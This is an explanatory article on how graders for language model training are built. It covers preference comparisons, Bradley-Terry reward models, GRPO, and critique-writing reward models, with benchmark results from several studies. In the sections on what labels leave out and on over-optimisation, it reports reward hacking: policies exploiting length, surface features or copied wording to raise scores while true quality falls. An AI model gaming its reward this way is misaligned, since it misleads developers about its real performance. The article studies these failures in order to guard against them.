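# Written critiques and pairwise comparisons as training signals for grading language model outputs

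## What it means to grade a model's output by comparison or by critique

A grader is a person or a model that judges how good a language model's output is. Developers need graders to score outputs during training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer truthfully or summarise an article well. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable and the others less so. The policy's behaviour therefore depends heavily on where the scores come from.

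For some tasks, a short program can supply the grades. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes the two rules used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One checked whether a mathematical answer was right or code passed its tests, and the other checked the format of the output. Most requests can't be checked this way. A summary, a letter of complaint or a piece of advice has no answer key for a program to compare it with.

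The common remedy is to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the rest of the method into two parts. First, a *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers, using a statistical formula for how people choose. The policy then trains on the scores. The reward model stands in for the annotators, who could not score every output that training produces. Human choices are still expensive to collect, so many developers now use a *judge* to make the choices instead, usually a general-purpose language model instructed to assess outputs. Reward models and judges are both graders. Developers also use them outside training, for instance to select the highest-scoring of many answers from a model or to mark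 a benchmark.

### An example with two summaries

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council voted seven to four in March to close a swimming pool in September because repairs would cost £2 million. The policy model writes two summaries of the report.

- Summary A: "The council voted in March to close the swimming pool because repairs would cost too much."
- Summary B: "In May the council voted seven to four to close the swimming pool. Repairs would cost £2 million. The pool shuts in September."

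Summary B has more in it, and it has the date of the vote wrong. A grader could record its opinion in several ways.

| Kind of judgment | What the grader records |
|---|---|
| Score | A: 67 out of 100. B: 53 out of 100. |
| Comparison | A is better than B. |
| Critique of one output | "B has the vote count, the cost and the closing month right. It puts the vote in May; the article has March." |
| Critique of a pair | "B is more detailed than A but misdates the vote. A leaves out the count and the cost and contains no error. A is better." |

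A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, and the stored result, here "A over B", is a *preference label*. The label doesn't record why the annotator chose A or how good either output is. An annotator who never noticed the date and simply likes short summaries would produce the same label, as would one who thought both summaries were poor but A slightly better. A grader that learns from this label alone cannot tell whether the date or the length decided the choice. To distinguish the two explanations, it would need other pairs, in which short summaries contain errors or long ones do not.

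The scores also show how far apart A and B are, on a scale that can also fit a third summary. Like the label, they don't show why one summary is better than the other.

A *critique* is a text that states the merits and flaws of one output, or the differences between two. A *verdict* is the grade or choice that a grader ends with, as distinct from the reasons for it. The critique of B locates the error and supplies the correction, so a person or a model could use it to repair the summary, but it gives no verdict. The critique of the pair gives its verdict in the last sentence. A critique may therefore come with or without a verdict, while a comparison is a verdict without reasons.

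A grader can choose the better output for the wrong reasons. Suppose it writes, "B gets the vote count wrong, so A is better." B's count of seven to four matches the article, so the grader has reported a flaw that B lacks and missed the one it has. Its preference label is still "A over B", as before. A *sound critique* makes true claims and names the flaws that decide which output is better, and this one does neither.

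Reward models differ in which of these records they produce. A *scalar reward model* returns one number for an output and no text. It is typically a language model with an added component, called a value head, that outputs the number, and it learns from preference labels. A *generative reward model* writes a critique and then states its verdict in text. Wu adds an intermediate design, the semi-scalar model, which has one component for the critique and another for the number. Both kinds of record can concern a single output or a pair. GenRM, one of the systems in the survey, blurs the line between scalar and generative models by asking a language model whether an answer is correct and using the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Wu attributes the popularity of numbers to their simplicity and their fit with reinforcement learning, but describes them as sparse and hard to interpret.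 Critiques carry more information, but some training algorithms cannot use them without further processing.

### How scores change the policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-R1 later used, turns scores into training updates by comparing outputs within a group. For each prompt, the policy writes several outputs and the grader scores each one. If the policy writes four summaries of the council article, including A and B, and they score 67, 61, 59 and 53, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is 5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives *advantages* of +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. It then gives each token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of the whole summary. The update therefore raises the probability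 of everything in A and lowers the probability of everything in B, including the vote count that B had right. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model keep the policy from moving too far at once. If all four summaries had scored 60, every advantage would be zero, and the scores would give the policy no direction to move in, whether the summaries were all excellent or all dreadful.

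Equal scores also make the standard deviation zero, so dividing by it is undefined. Standard GRPO sets the advantages to zero by convention, as *ExTra* (2026) explains, and only the penalty for straying, if the developer uses one, still acts on the policy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, deals with the waste by sampling extra prompts and dropping those whose outputs are all right or all wrong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same property more favorably, as a natural curriculum, because learning concentrates on prompts that the policy gets right only some of the time.

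This arithmetic has two consequences for a grader. First, a grader that cannot tell a good summary from a slightly better one, and gives both the same mark, contributes nothing on the prompts where the policy has become competent. Second, small differences in score count as much as large ones. If the four summaries had scored 60.7, 60.1, 59.9 and 59.3, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the advantages would have been the same as before. A grader's slight misjudgment can therefore decide which way the policy moves when outputs are nearly equal in quality.

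GRPO considers only how an output compares with the others in its group, so it suits graders that learned from comparisons. *DeepSeekMath* makes the same point, noting that such reward models are mostly trained on pairs of outputs to the same question. PPO, an older method, measures each output against an estimate from a second trained network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

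*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores every step of a solution. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Like a critique, these scores show roughly where an output went wrong, but they don't show what the mistake was.

Researchers also train graders by reinforcement learning. The grader is then the policy, and something has to score its output, a critique ending in a verdict. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the verdict is correct. A *process reward* depends on the quality of the critique and often comes from a *critique grader*, a model that judges critiques. (Much of the literature, including Wu's survey, instead uses "outcome" and "process" to distinguish scoring a whole output from scoring the steps within it.) In the council example, suppose a grader writes four critiques of the pair that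 all conclude "A is better", three because of the date and one because of the vote count. An outcome reward gives all four the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. A process reward could separate the false critique from the rest, provided that whoever or whatever assigns it can tell which critique is false.

### Where a critique can enter

GRPO takes numerical rewards as input, so a written critique must either be converted into a number or reach the policy another way. It can enter at three places.

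One way to use a critique is to have the grader write out the merits and flaws of an output, or read a critique that another model wrote, before giving a grade. Wu's survey lists CLoud and Critic-RM among the reward models that combine critiques with a numerical score in this way. The policy never sees the critique, so the critique can help only by making the score more accurate.

A critique can also help a judge who did not write it. For example, a model might list suspected bugs in a program for a human reviewer to check before deciding whether the program is acceptable. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code, is one such system. The judge may be a person or another model, and may well know less than the critic. Because the judge makes the final decision, the critique matters only through what it leads the judge to notice or believe. A persuasive critique that contains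 a false claim could therefore leave the judge worse off than having no critique at all.

Finally, critiques can be used to train the policy itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that build training examples from an input, a critique of the model's first attempt, and a revised output. Developers have disagreed about whether to include the critique in training. Early work by Scheurer and colleagues used the critique to obtain a better output, then trained the model on that output alone. A later method called ALT included the critique so that the model could learn how a given remark leads to a given correction. With the council summaries, the first approach would show the policy only the corrected B, while the second would also show it the comment about May and March.

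Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the critique's language each one keeps. At one end, the model trains on the full critique. Next come methods that use a judgment only to select which outputs to train on, then methods that reduce it to a mark for each step. At the other end, the judgment is a single preference between two outputs. On this view, a preference label is a critique with everything but the verdict removed, although most annotators who supply labels never write the critique down.

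Critiques are also commonly used without changing a model's parameters. For example, someone tells a model that step 3 of its calculation should divide by 2, not 4, and the model corrects that answer, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Such exchanges can later become training material. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. If its developers then collect the successful and failed attempts and train the agent to prefer the successful ones, the agent reads the full error messages during the task, but training uses only the comparison between attempts. Similarly, a robot can treat a spoken correction as evidence of what the person wants and infer a reward from it, or the correction can change the robot's movement directly.

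### Four views

Researchers disagree about which of these uses deserves the effort. Four positions recur.

- Graders should learn from comparisons alone, because people can supply them quickly and in large numbers and a grader can learn a usable score from them without any written reasons.
- Graders should write a critique first, because a verdict that follows an explicit search for flaws has more to rest on than a number produced in one step.
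- Critiques should go to a judge who is weaker than the model under judgment, because such a judge can often confirm a flaw that it could not have found.
- The policy should train on the critique itself, because a score conveys that an output was poor and leaves out how to improve it.

A developer can combine comparisons and critiques, and the disagreement is mostly about what makes a critique worth producing. If a right verdict were good evidence of a sound critique, developers could train critique-writing graders with preference labels and an outcome reward, and people would have little need to read the critiques. If it is weak evidence, developers need another standard for grading critiques. The rival candidates are agreement with what people say about the same output, the validity of each claim, and the quality of the revision that a critique produces. These standards can conflict. In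 the council example, a critique that complained only about B's length might match many readers' opinions, but a revision that followed it would still place the vote in May.

The risk from a wrong critique differs across the four positions. A grader that learns only from comparisons has no critiques to mislead it, though its labels can be wrong. A grader that writes its own critique may reach the wrong verdict because of an error in it, and a weaker judge may accept a critique's claim of a flaw that does not exist. A policy that trains on the false remark about the vote count could learn to change a correct figure.

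## The case for training graders on comparisons alone

Two annotators can agree that Summary A of the council article is better than Summary B, yet one may give A 67 out of 100 and the other 80 because they interpret the scale differently. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't need a scale. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for long-form writing, describes relative comparison as often more natural and reliable than absolute scoring. Supporters add that a comparison takes one click, while a critique takes a paragraph of careful writing. The same budget therefore buys many more judgments, enough for individual mistakes to cancel out. The policy's update uses only numbers, so if comparisons can supply good ones, written reasons seem to add cost without an obvious benefit.

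### From choices to scores

The usual formula for turning choices into scores comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. Their model gives each output a reward r, which can be any number, and a strength exp(r), which is always positive. An output's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

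Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), or σ(r_A − r_B), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so the labels can't show whether both outputs were good or both were bad. GRPO doesn't need this information because it subtracts the group's average from every score.

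Nobody knows the rewards in advance. A scalar reward model computes them from the prompt and the output, and training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent labels is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss for one label is then

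loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This loss raises the chosen output's reward and lowers the rejected output's, each with a gradient of magnitude 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The magnitude is 0.27 when the chosen output's reward is higher by 1 and 0.73 when it is lower by 1, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most.

Suppose output A's true reward is 1.2 and output B's is 0.2. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so A should win 73% of comparisons. If haste and misclicks reverse 20% of the labels at random, A's recorded share becomes 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 64%. That share corresponds to a gap of about 0.57, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.57 instead of 1 but still ranks A first. Any rate of random reversal below one half preserves the order of every pair. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which would cancel a shrinkage that affected all gaps equally.

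But large gaps shrink more than small ones. With the same 20% of reversals, a gap of 3 falls to about 1.2, and no gap can exceed 1.39, because the better output's recorded win rate can't rise above 80%. A disastrous output therefore looks closer to a poor one than it should. Noise also increases the number of labels needed. Establishing that A beats B takes about three times as many labels when A's recorded win rate is 64% as when it is 73%.

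All of this assumes the errors are random. If annotators favour long summaries, the reversals fall mainly on pairs where the shorter summary is better, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### From video clips to direct preference optimization

Christiano and colleagues (2017) made the method prominent in deep reinforcement learning. They showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward model to their choices. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied it to general requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several outputs at a time, which further reduced the work per comparison, since a ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons.

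Rafailov and colleagues (2023) then removed the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known result about training with a penalty of weight λ for straying from a reference model. The best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/λ). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

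r = λ log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The remaining loss contains only the policy's own probabilities, which lets the developer train the policy directly on preference labels.

### Rewarding one output with a grader that only compares

A scalar reward model can score a single output. Many generative reward models read two outputs and choose one, and developers would like to use them because they often rank pairs more accurately. To get a reward from such a grader, developers usually show it the policy's output beside a reference output and use the probability of the label "A". *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label is almost settled once the grader has written out its reasoning, so its probability tends to be near 0 or 1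 and reveals little about how much better one output is than the other.

Their alternative is a tournament in which the grader compares the outputs in a GRPO group with one another, and each output's reward is the number it beats. With a consistent grader, the four council summaries that scored 67, 61, 59 and 53 would get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO converts to advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The original scores gave +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. *ArenaRL* (2026) had earlier proposed tournament rewards for agents on open-ended tasks, where single scores often fail to separate one good attempt from another.

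The grader's comparisons may form a cycle, with A ranked above C, C above D and D above A. Wang and colleagues repeat each comparison, take a majority vote, and resolve cycles by keeping the preferences with the most votes.

In the other version, the grader compares each of the policy's outputs with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers to the same prompt from a reference model, and not with the other outputs. The reward is the number of anchors the output beats. Whether this is more efficient than a full tournament, as Wang and colleagues present it, depends on the number of outputs and anchors. A full tournament among eight outputs takes 28 comparisons, while comparing eight outputs with eight anchors takes 64. With eight anchors, this method takes fewer comparisons only for groups of more than 17 outputs.

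Anchors have the advantage of staying fixed while the policy changes. They also give some indication of how much the outputs differ in quality. A consistent tournament can't do this, because its win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0 whether the last summary is slightly worse than the third or nonsense. But once the policy improves so much that every output beats every anchor, the whole group earns the same reward and the policy learns nothing more. A tournament still ranks the outputs at that point, although the ranking is noise if they are equally good.

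Wang and colleagues tested both versions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results below are for a policy that reasons before it answers, with graders of the same size. The first three columns are chat benchmarks, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems with known answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
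| DPO | 29.8 | 7.0 | 48.8 | 39.6 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, label probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, tournament | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, tournament, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Generative, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Generative, anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The most informative contrast is between label probability and the unvoted tournament or anchors, because they differ only in how they convert judgments into rewards. Replacing label probability with either alternative raises scores by three to four points on AlpacaEval2 and five to seven on MATH-500. The MATH-500 gain matters because that benchmark has an answer key, whereas model judges score the chat benchmarks and might share the grader's preferences. Voting helped less reliably when the policy answered without reasoning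 first, and in two cases it slightly lowered a chat score. Adding anchors helped up to a point, but performance levelled off or dipped at 256.

These results are good evidence for using comparisons as rewards, but weaker evidence for training on comparisons alone, because the generative graders learned from people's written feedback as well as their labels. The scalar model was the only one trained on just the labels.

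### What a label leaves out

The 40,500 labels in HelpSteer3, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, hold at most 40,500 bits, about as much as 800 words of plain text. Critics of comparisons find it odd to pay people to read two answers closely and then keep only which one they preferred.

The standard reply is that the grader starts as a language model that can already recognise a wrong date or a rude tone, so the labels only have to show how much each quality matters. One pair can't show whether the date or the length decided the preference, but thousands of varied pairs can, as long as the qualities vary independently. Length often doesn't vary independently of quality, because a fuller answer is frequently also a better one, so a grader can score well on most pairs by rewarding length itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the resulting "length hacking" among the standard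 failures of preference learning and gives normalisation for length as the remedy. Developers can correct only for shortcuts they know about, such as length.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a policy trained with a reward that measured only surface features of legal answers. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing itself, while its accuracy fell. The reward was not learned from comparisons, so the experiment shows how bad the outcome can get when a reward relies on shortcuts, but not how often preference labels produce such a reward.

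Written reasons don't remove the problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case reported by Wahi in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected wording but identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Training too hard against the grader

A grader's errors matter more as training continues, because the policy moves towards whatever the grader overrates. *Over-optimisation* is the point at which a higher score from the grader goes with lower true quality. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models on its preferences, then optimised against those and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws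 n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score from the trained reward model.

For best-of-n, their curve has the form

gold reward = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K

where K measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. The gain peaks at K = (d₁/2d₂)² and is gone at four times that distance. If d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0.25, for example, the peak comes at K = 4, roughly the best of 150 samples.

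An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the curve bends. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The grader's reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which only the third answer has, at full strength. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Lowering λ, the weight of the penalty for straying, makes the optimisation stronger.

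| Strength of optimisation | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Before training, this grader would rank more than 90% of pairs of different answers correctly, because the third answer rarely appears. High accuracy on a sample of ordinary comparisons therefore does not rule out over-optimisation.

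Defenders of comparisons reply that an imperfect grader needn't cause a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score* gives the simplest example, a grader that scores every output too high by the same amount. It still ranks outputs correctly, so choosing the best of n by its scores can't systematically reduce quality. This is the one error that Bradley-Terry training can never rule out, because the labels don't determine the zero point of the scores. The decline comes from errors that favour particular kinds of output.

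Developers can also stop early, raise the penalty, or collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the grader. In the example, fresh labels would soon expose the third answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which uses no separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. It is unsettled how much additional labels would postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they identified no explicit law for its effect.

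### Comparisons that experts find hard

The argument that noise averages out holds only if annotators are right more often than not. That is in doubt for the judgments collected in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before discussion, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched another's 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for the small minority of revised judgments in which the researcher also reported strong confidence.

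If every pair had a right answer and researchers erred independently, 68% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 20% of the time, the same noise as in the example of A and B. Collecting many labels could average that noise away. But when Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions, they attributed only 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. More labels would settle those disagreements by majority opinion, which isn't necessarily correct.

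The final benchmark has 92 pairs, all from confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This filter raised agreement considerably, but it required scores, which preference labels alone would not have provided. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, narrowly above chance, and no other model was clearly better than guessing. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs drawn from different questions.

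The study also tested whether comparing is easier than scoring for models. When Fable 5 scored each proposal separately, its scores implied the right preference 58% of the time, against 60% when it saw both together, a difference of about two of the 92 pairs.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments but the models had not. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked through their judgments. It also argued that a capable reasoning model should be able to substitute extra thinking for discussion. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but it was the only model that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

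## The case for making the grader write a critique first

Supporters of written critiques expect graders in general to gain from extra reasoning, as Fable 5 did. They argue that writing lets a grader do more computation before it chooses. A scalar reward model scores an output in a single pass through the network. It does as much computation per word on a thank-you note as on a proof, and it cannot write down intermediate results. A grader that writes first makes another pass for every token it adds, and each pass can use the text so far. It can also write more about a hard case than an easy one. To catch the wrong date in Summary B of the council article, it can write the article's date next to the summary's before choosing.

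Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example from school mathematics. A man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. A model's solution left out the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, and so gave his saving as $42 instead of $34. A grader that returned only a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while one that wrote out its check calculated the $16 correctly and gave it 0.0015.

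### A critique followed by a number

The smallest change to a scalar reward model is to have it write a critique and then score the output and the critique together. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, did this by adding a value head to a language model that could still write text. They took prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, and drew two answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better answer and wrote a critique of each. Training then had three steps:

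1. The grader learned to imitate the large model's critiques.
2. It wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and these replaced the large model's in the dataset.
3. It learned to score each answer together with its own critique, while still practising critique writing.

The loss in the third step is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, its critique) − r(rejected, its critique)) − w log P(both critiques)

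The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique added to each input. The second term rewards the grader for assigning high probability to the critiques, and w is that term's weight.

Graders that wrote critiques were more accurate than ordinary scalar models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with known preferences. Their average accuracy was 4.65 percentage points higher at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the grader picked the best of 16 answers. On the ArenaHard chat benchmark, the win rate of the chosen answers rose by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 at 70 billion. The same 405-billion-parameter model labelled the training data and judged those wins, so the result partly measures how well the grader learned that model's preferences.

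The second step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the value head on the large model's critiques rather than the grader's own, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller grader and 3.03 for the larger. This made the smaller grader worse than one with no critiques. The large model's critiques were presumably better, but they are not available when the grader is in use. The value head then has to score answers using the grader's own critiques, including their mistakes, so it needs to be trained on them.

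This recipe depends on a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed that dependence with Critic-RM. The model writes several critiques of each answer in a pair, each with a score from 1 to 10. If the chosen answer's average score is no higher than the rejected answer's, Critic-RM discards the pair. The model then refines the remaining critiques, either by merging them into summaries or by scoring them and keeping the best.

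Critic-RM's training combines a loss for writing critiques with a loss for predicting preferences. Critique writing improves with several passes through varied examples, while preference prediction tends to overfit after one. Critic-RM therefore trains only on critiques until the last pass, during which it steadily shifts weight to the preference loss. Yu and colleagues report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and judges.

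The preference filter would still pass the false remark about B's vote count if it came with a low mark for B. The source of a critique also matters. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques from weaker and stronger writers, with uneven results.

### A verdict in words

Zhang and colleagues dropped the value head. Their grader reads a solution to a problem and answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The loss is −log P(Yes) for a correct solution and −log P(No) for an incorrect one, and the score is P(Yes). In the critique version, the grader first checks the solution step by step, and the loss covers every token of the check as well as the final Yes or No. They also trained the grader to imitate correct solutions, which made it better at grading.

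Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Keeping only critiques with the right verdict left many poor ones, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Gemini a reference solution to use when writing each critique, then filtered the critiques by verdict.

Using the critique-writing grader to choose among Gemini's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, which the grader had not trained on, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%. But these gains are measured against a single solution, with no grader to select it. On a test of abstract algebra, most of the improvement came from having a grader at all. A single solution was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 50% for the best of 32 chosen by a scalar grader and 53.5% for the best of 32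 chosen by the critique-writing grader.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) applied the idea to preferences and included, as a control, a grader trained to name the better answer without writing a critique. The critique-writing versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were trained on their own attempts. One learned to imitate only the critiques that led to the right verdict. Another used the DPO loss, with a critique that led to the right verdict as the chosen output and one that led to the wrong verdict as the rejected output.

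Imitation did not improve accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, scoring 67.4% against the untrained model's 67.75%. The DPO version reached 73.9%, but the control and the scalar models were also at 73% to 74%. On RewardBench, which was less familiar material, the DPO version scored 81.9% and the control 78.9%. When Mahan and colleagues repeated the training on UltraInteract, which contains mathematics, code and logic, the DPO version scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the control 70.8%, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, though, the scalar models led by about four points. Writing a critique first seems to help most when the pairs being graded are unlike the grader's training data.

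### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Developers have mostly stopped using these 2024 recipes. In 2025 they turned to reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which doesn't require example critiques for the grader to imitate, at least in this stage of training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM to write critiques before giving marks. For each request, the grader writes a set of principles, such as accuracy or brevity, then uses them to critique the answers and gives each a mark from 1 to 10. A warm-up stage trains the grader on its own correct attempts, leaving out requests that it always gets right. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then gives it a reward of +1 if the best answer has the highest mark and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer to grade, the grader earns +1 only if its mark equals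 the known one.

Their comparison is unusually fair because they built the competing graders from the same model, Gemma-2-27B, and trained each on all the data its design could use. In the table, PPE is a benchmark with one part based on people's preferences and one on tasks with checkable answers. RMB is another collection of preference tests.

| Grader | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
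|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one critique each, DeepSeek-GRM beats the scalar model by only 1.3 points on average and loses on two of the four tests. It does worst on checkable answers, where an explicit search for errors should help most. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct reasoning, while a generative grader must be able to examine the full solution.

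Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed that weakness in *RM-R1* by varying the procedure to suit the type of request. Their grader first classifies a request as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and applies them. They first trained the grader on 8,700 worked examples in which stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explained why the preferred answer was better. They then trained it with GRPO on public preference data that included code and mathematics, again giving +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

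At 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 averaged about 81% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. The lead came entirely from RM-Bench, the benchmark that demands the most reasoning, where the better 32-billion version of RM-R1 scored 83.9% and INF-ORM scored 70.9%. INF-ORM scored higher than that version on the other two benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 averaged 73.9%, below the 77.5% of a scalar model with 8 billion.

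J1, a judge Meta trained in 2025, also learned by reinforcement learning from its verdicts, with an added reward for giving the same verdict when the two outputs were swapped. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 among the graders that state their criteria before judging. People can inspect these criteria, but the model being trained can exploit whatever the criteria leave out.

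### Voting over several critiques

A generative grader can judge the same output many times, because sampling produces a different critique each time. Zhang and colleagues average P(Yes) over K critiques:

score = (P₁(Yes) + P₂(Yes) + … + P_K(Yes)) / K

Graders that choose between two outputs can take a majority vote. DeepSeek-GRM instead adds up the scores from its critiques, so 32 critiques turn a 1-to-10 scale into a 32-to-320 scale, which can separate answers that would otherwise tie.

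Voting over several critiques, like collecting more labels, averages out random errors but not consistent ones. If a grader prefers the better output in 60% of its critiques of a pair, a majority vote over nine critiques is right 73% of the time. If it prefers the better output in only 40% of them, the majority vote is right 27% of the time.

The reported gain from voting depends on the baseline. DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9 when it always picks the most probable next token, which produces the same critique every time. Voting needs varied critiques, so the grader must choose tokens with some randomness, and a single critique generated this way averages only 67.9. Eight votes raise the average to 70.6, and 32 votes raise it to 71.0, which is 3.1 points above the single random critique but 1.1 above the deterministic one.

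Liu and colleagues improved their results further by discarding bad critiques. They trained a critique grader, called a meta RM, to predict whether a critique had led to the right verdict, and used only the higher-rated half in the vote. Eight critiques with this filter scored 72.0 on average, higher than 32 critiques without it.

Voting helped Critique-out-Loud much less. Ankner and colleagues saw an improvement only on reasoning tasks, of at most 0.70 points, and accuracy on longer solutions declined after eight critiques. They also found no gain from voting when picking the best of several answers.

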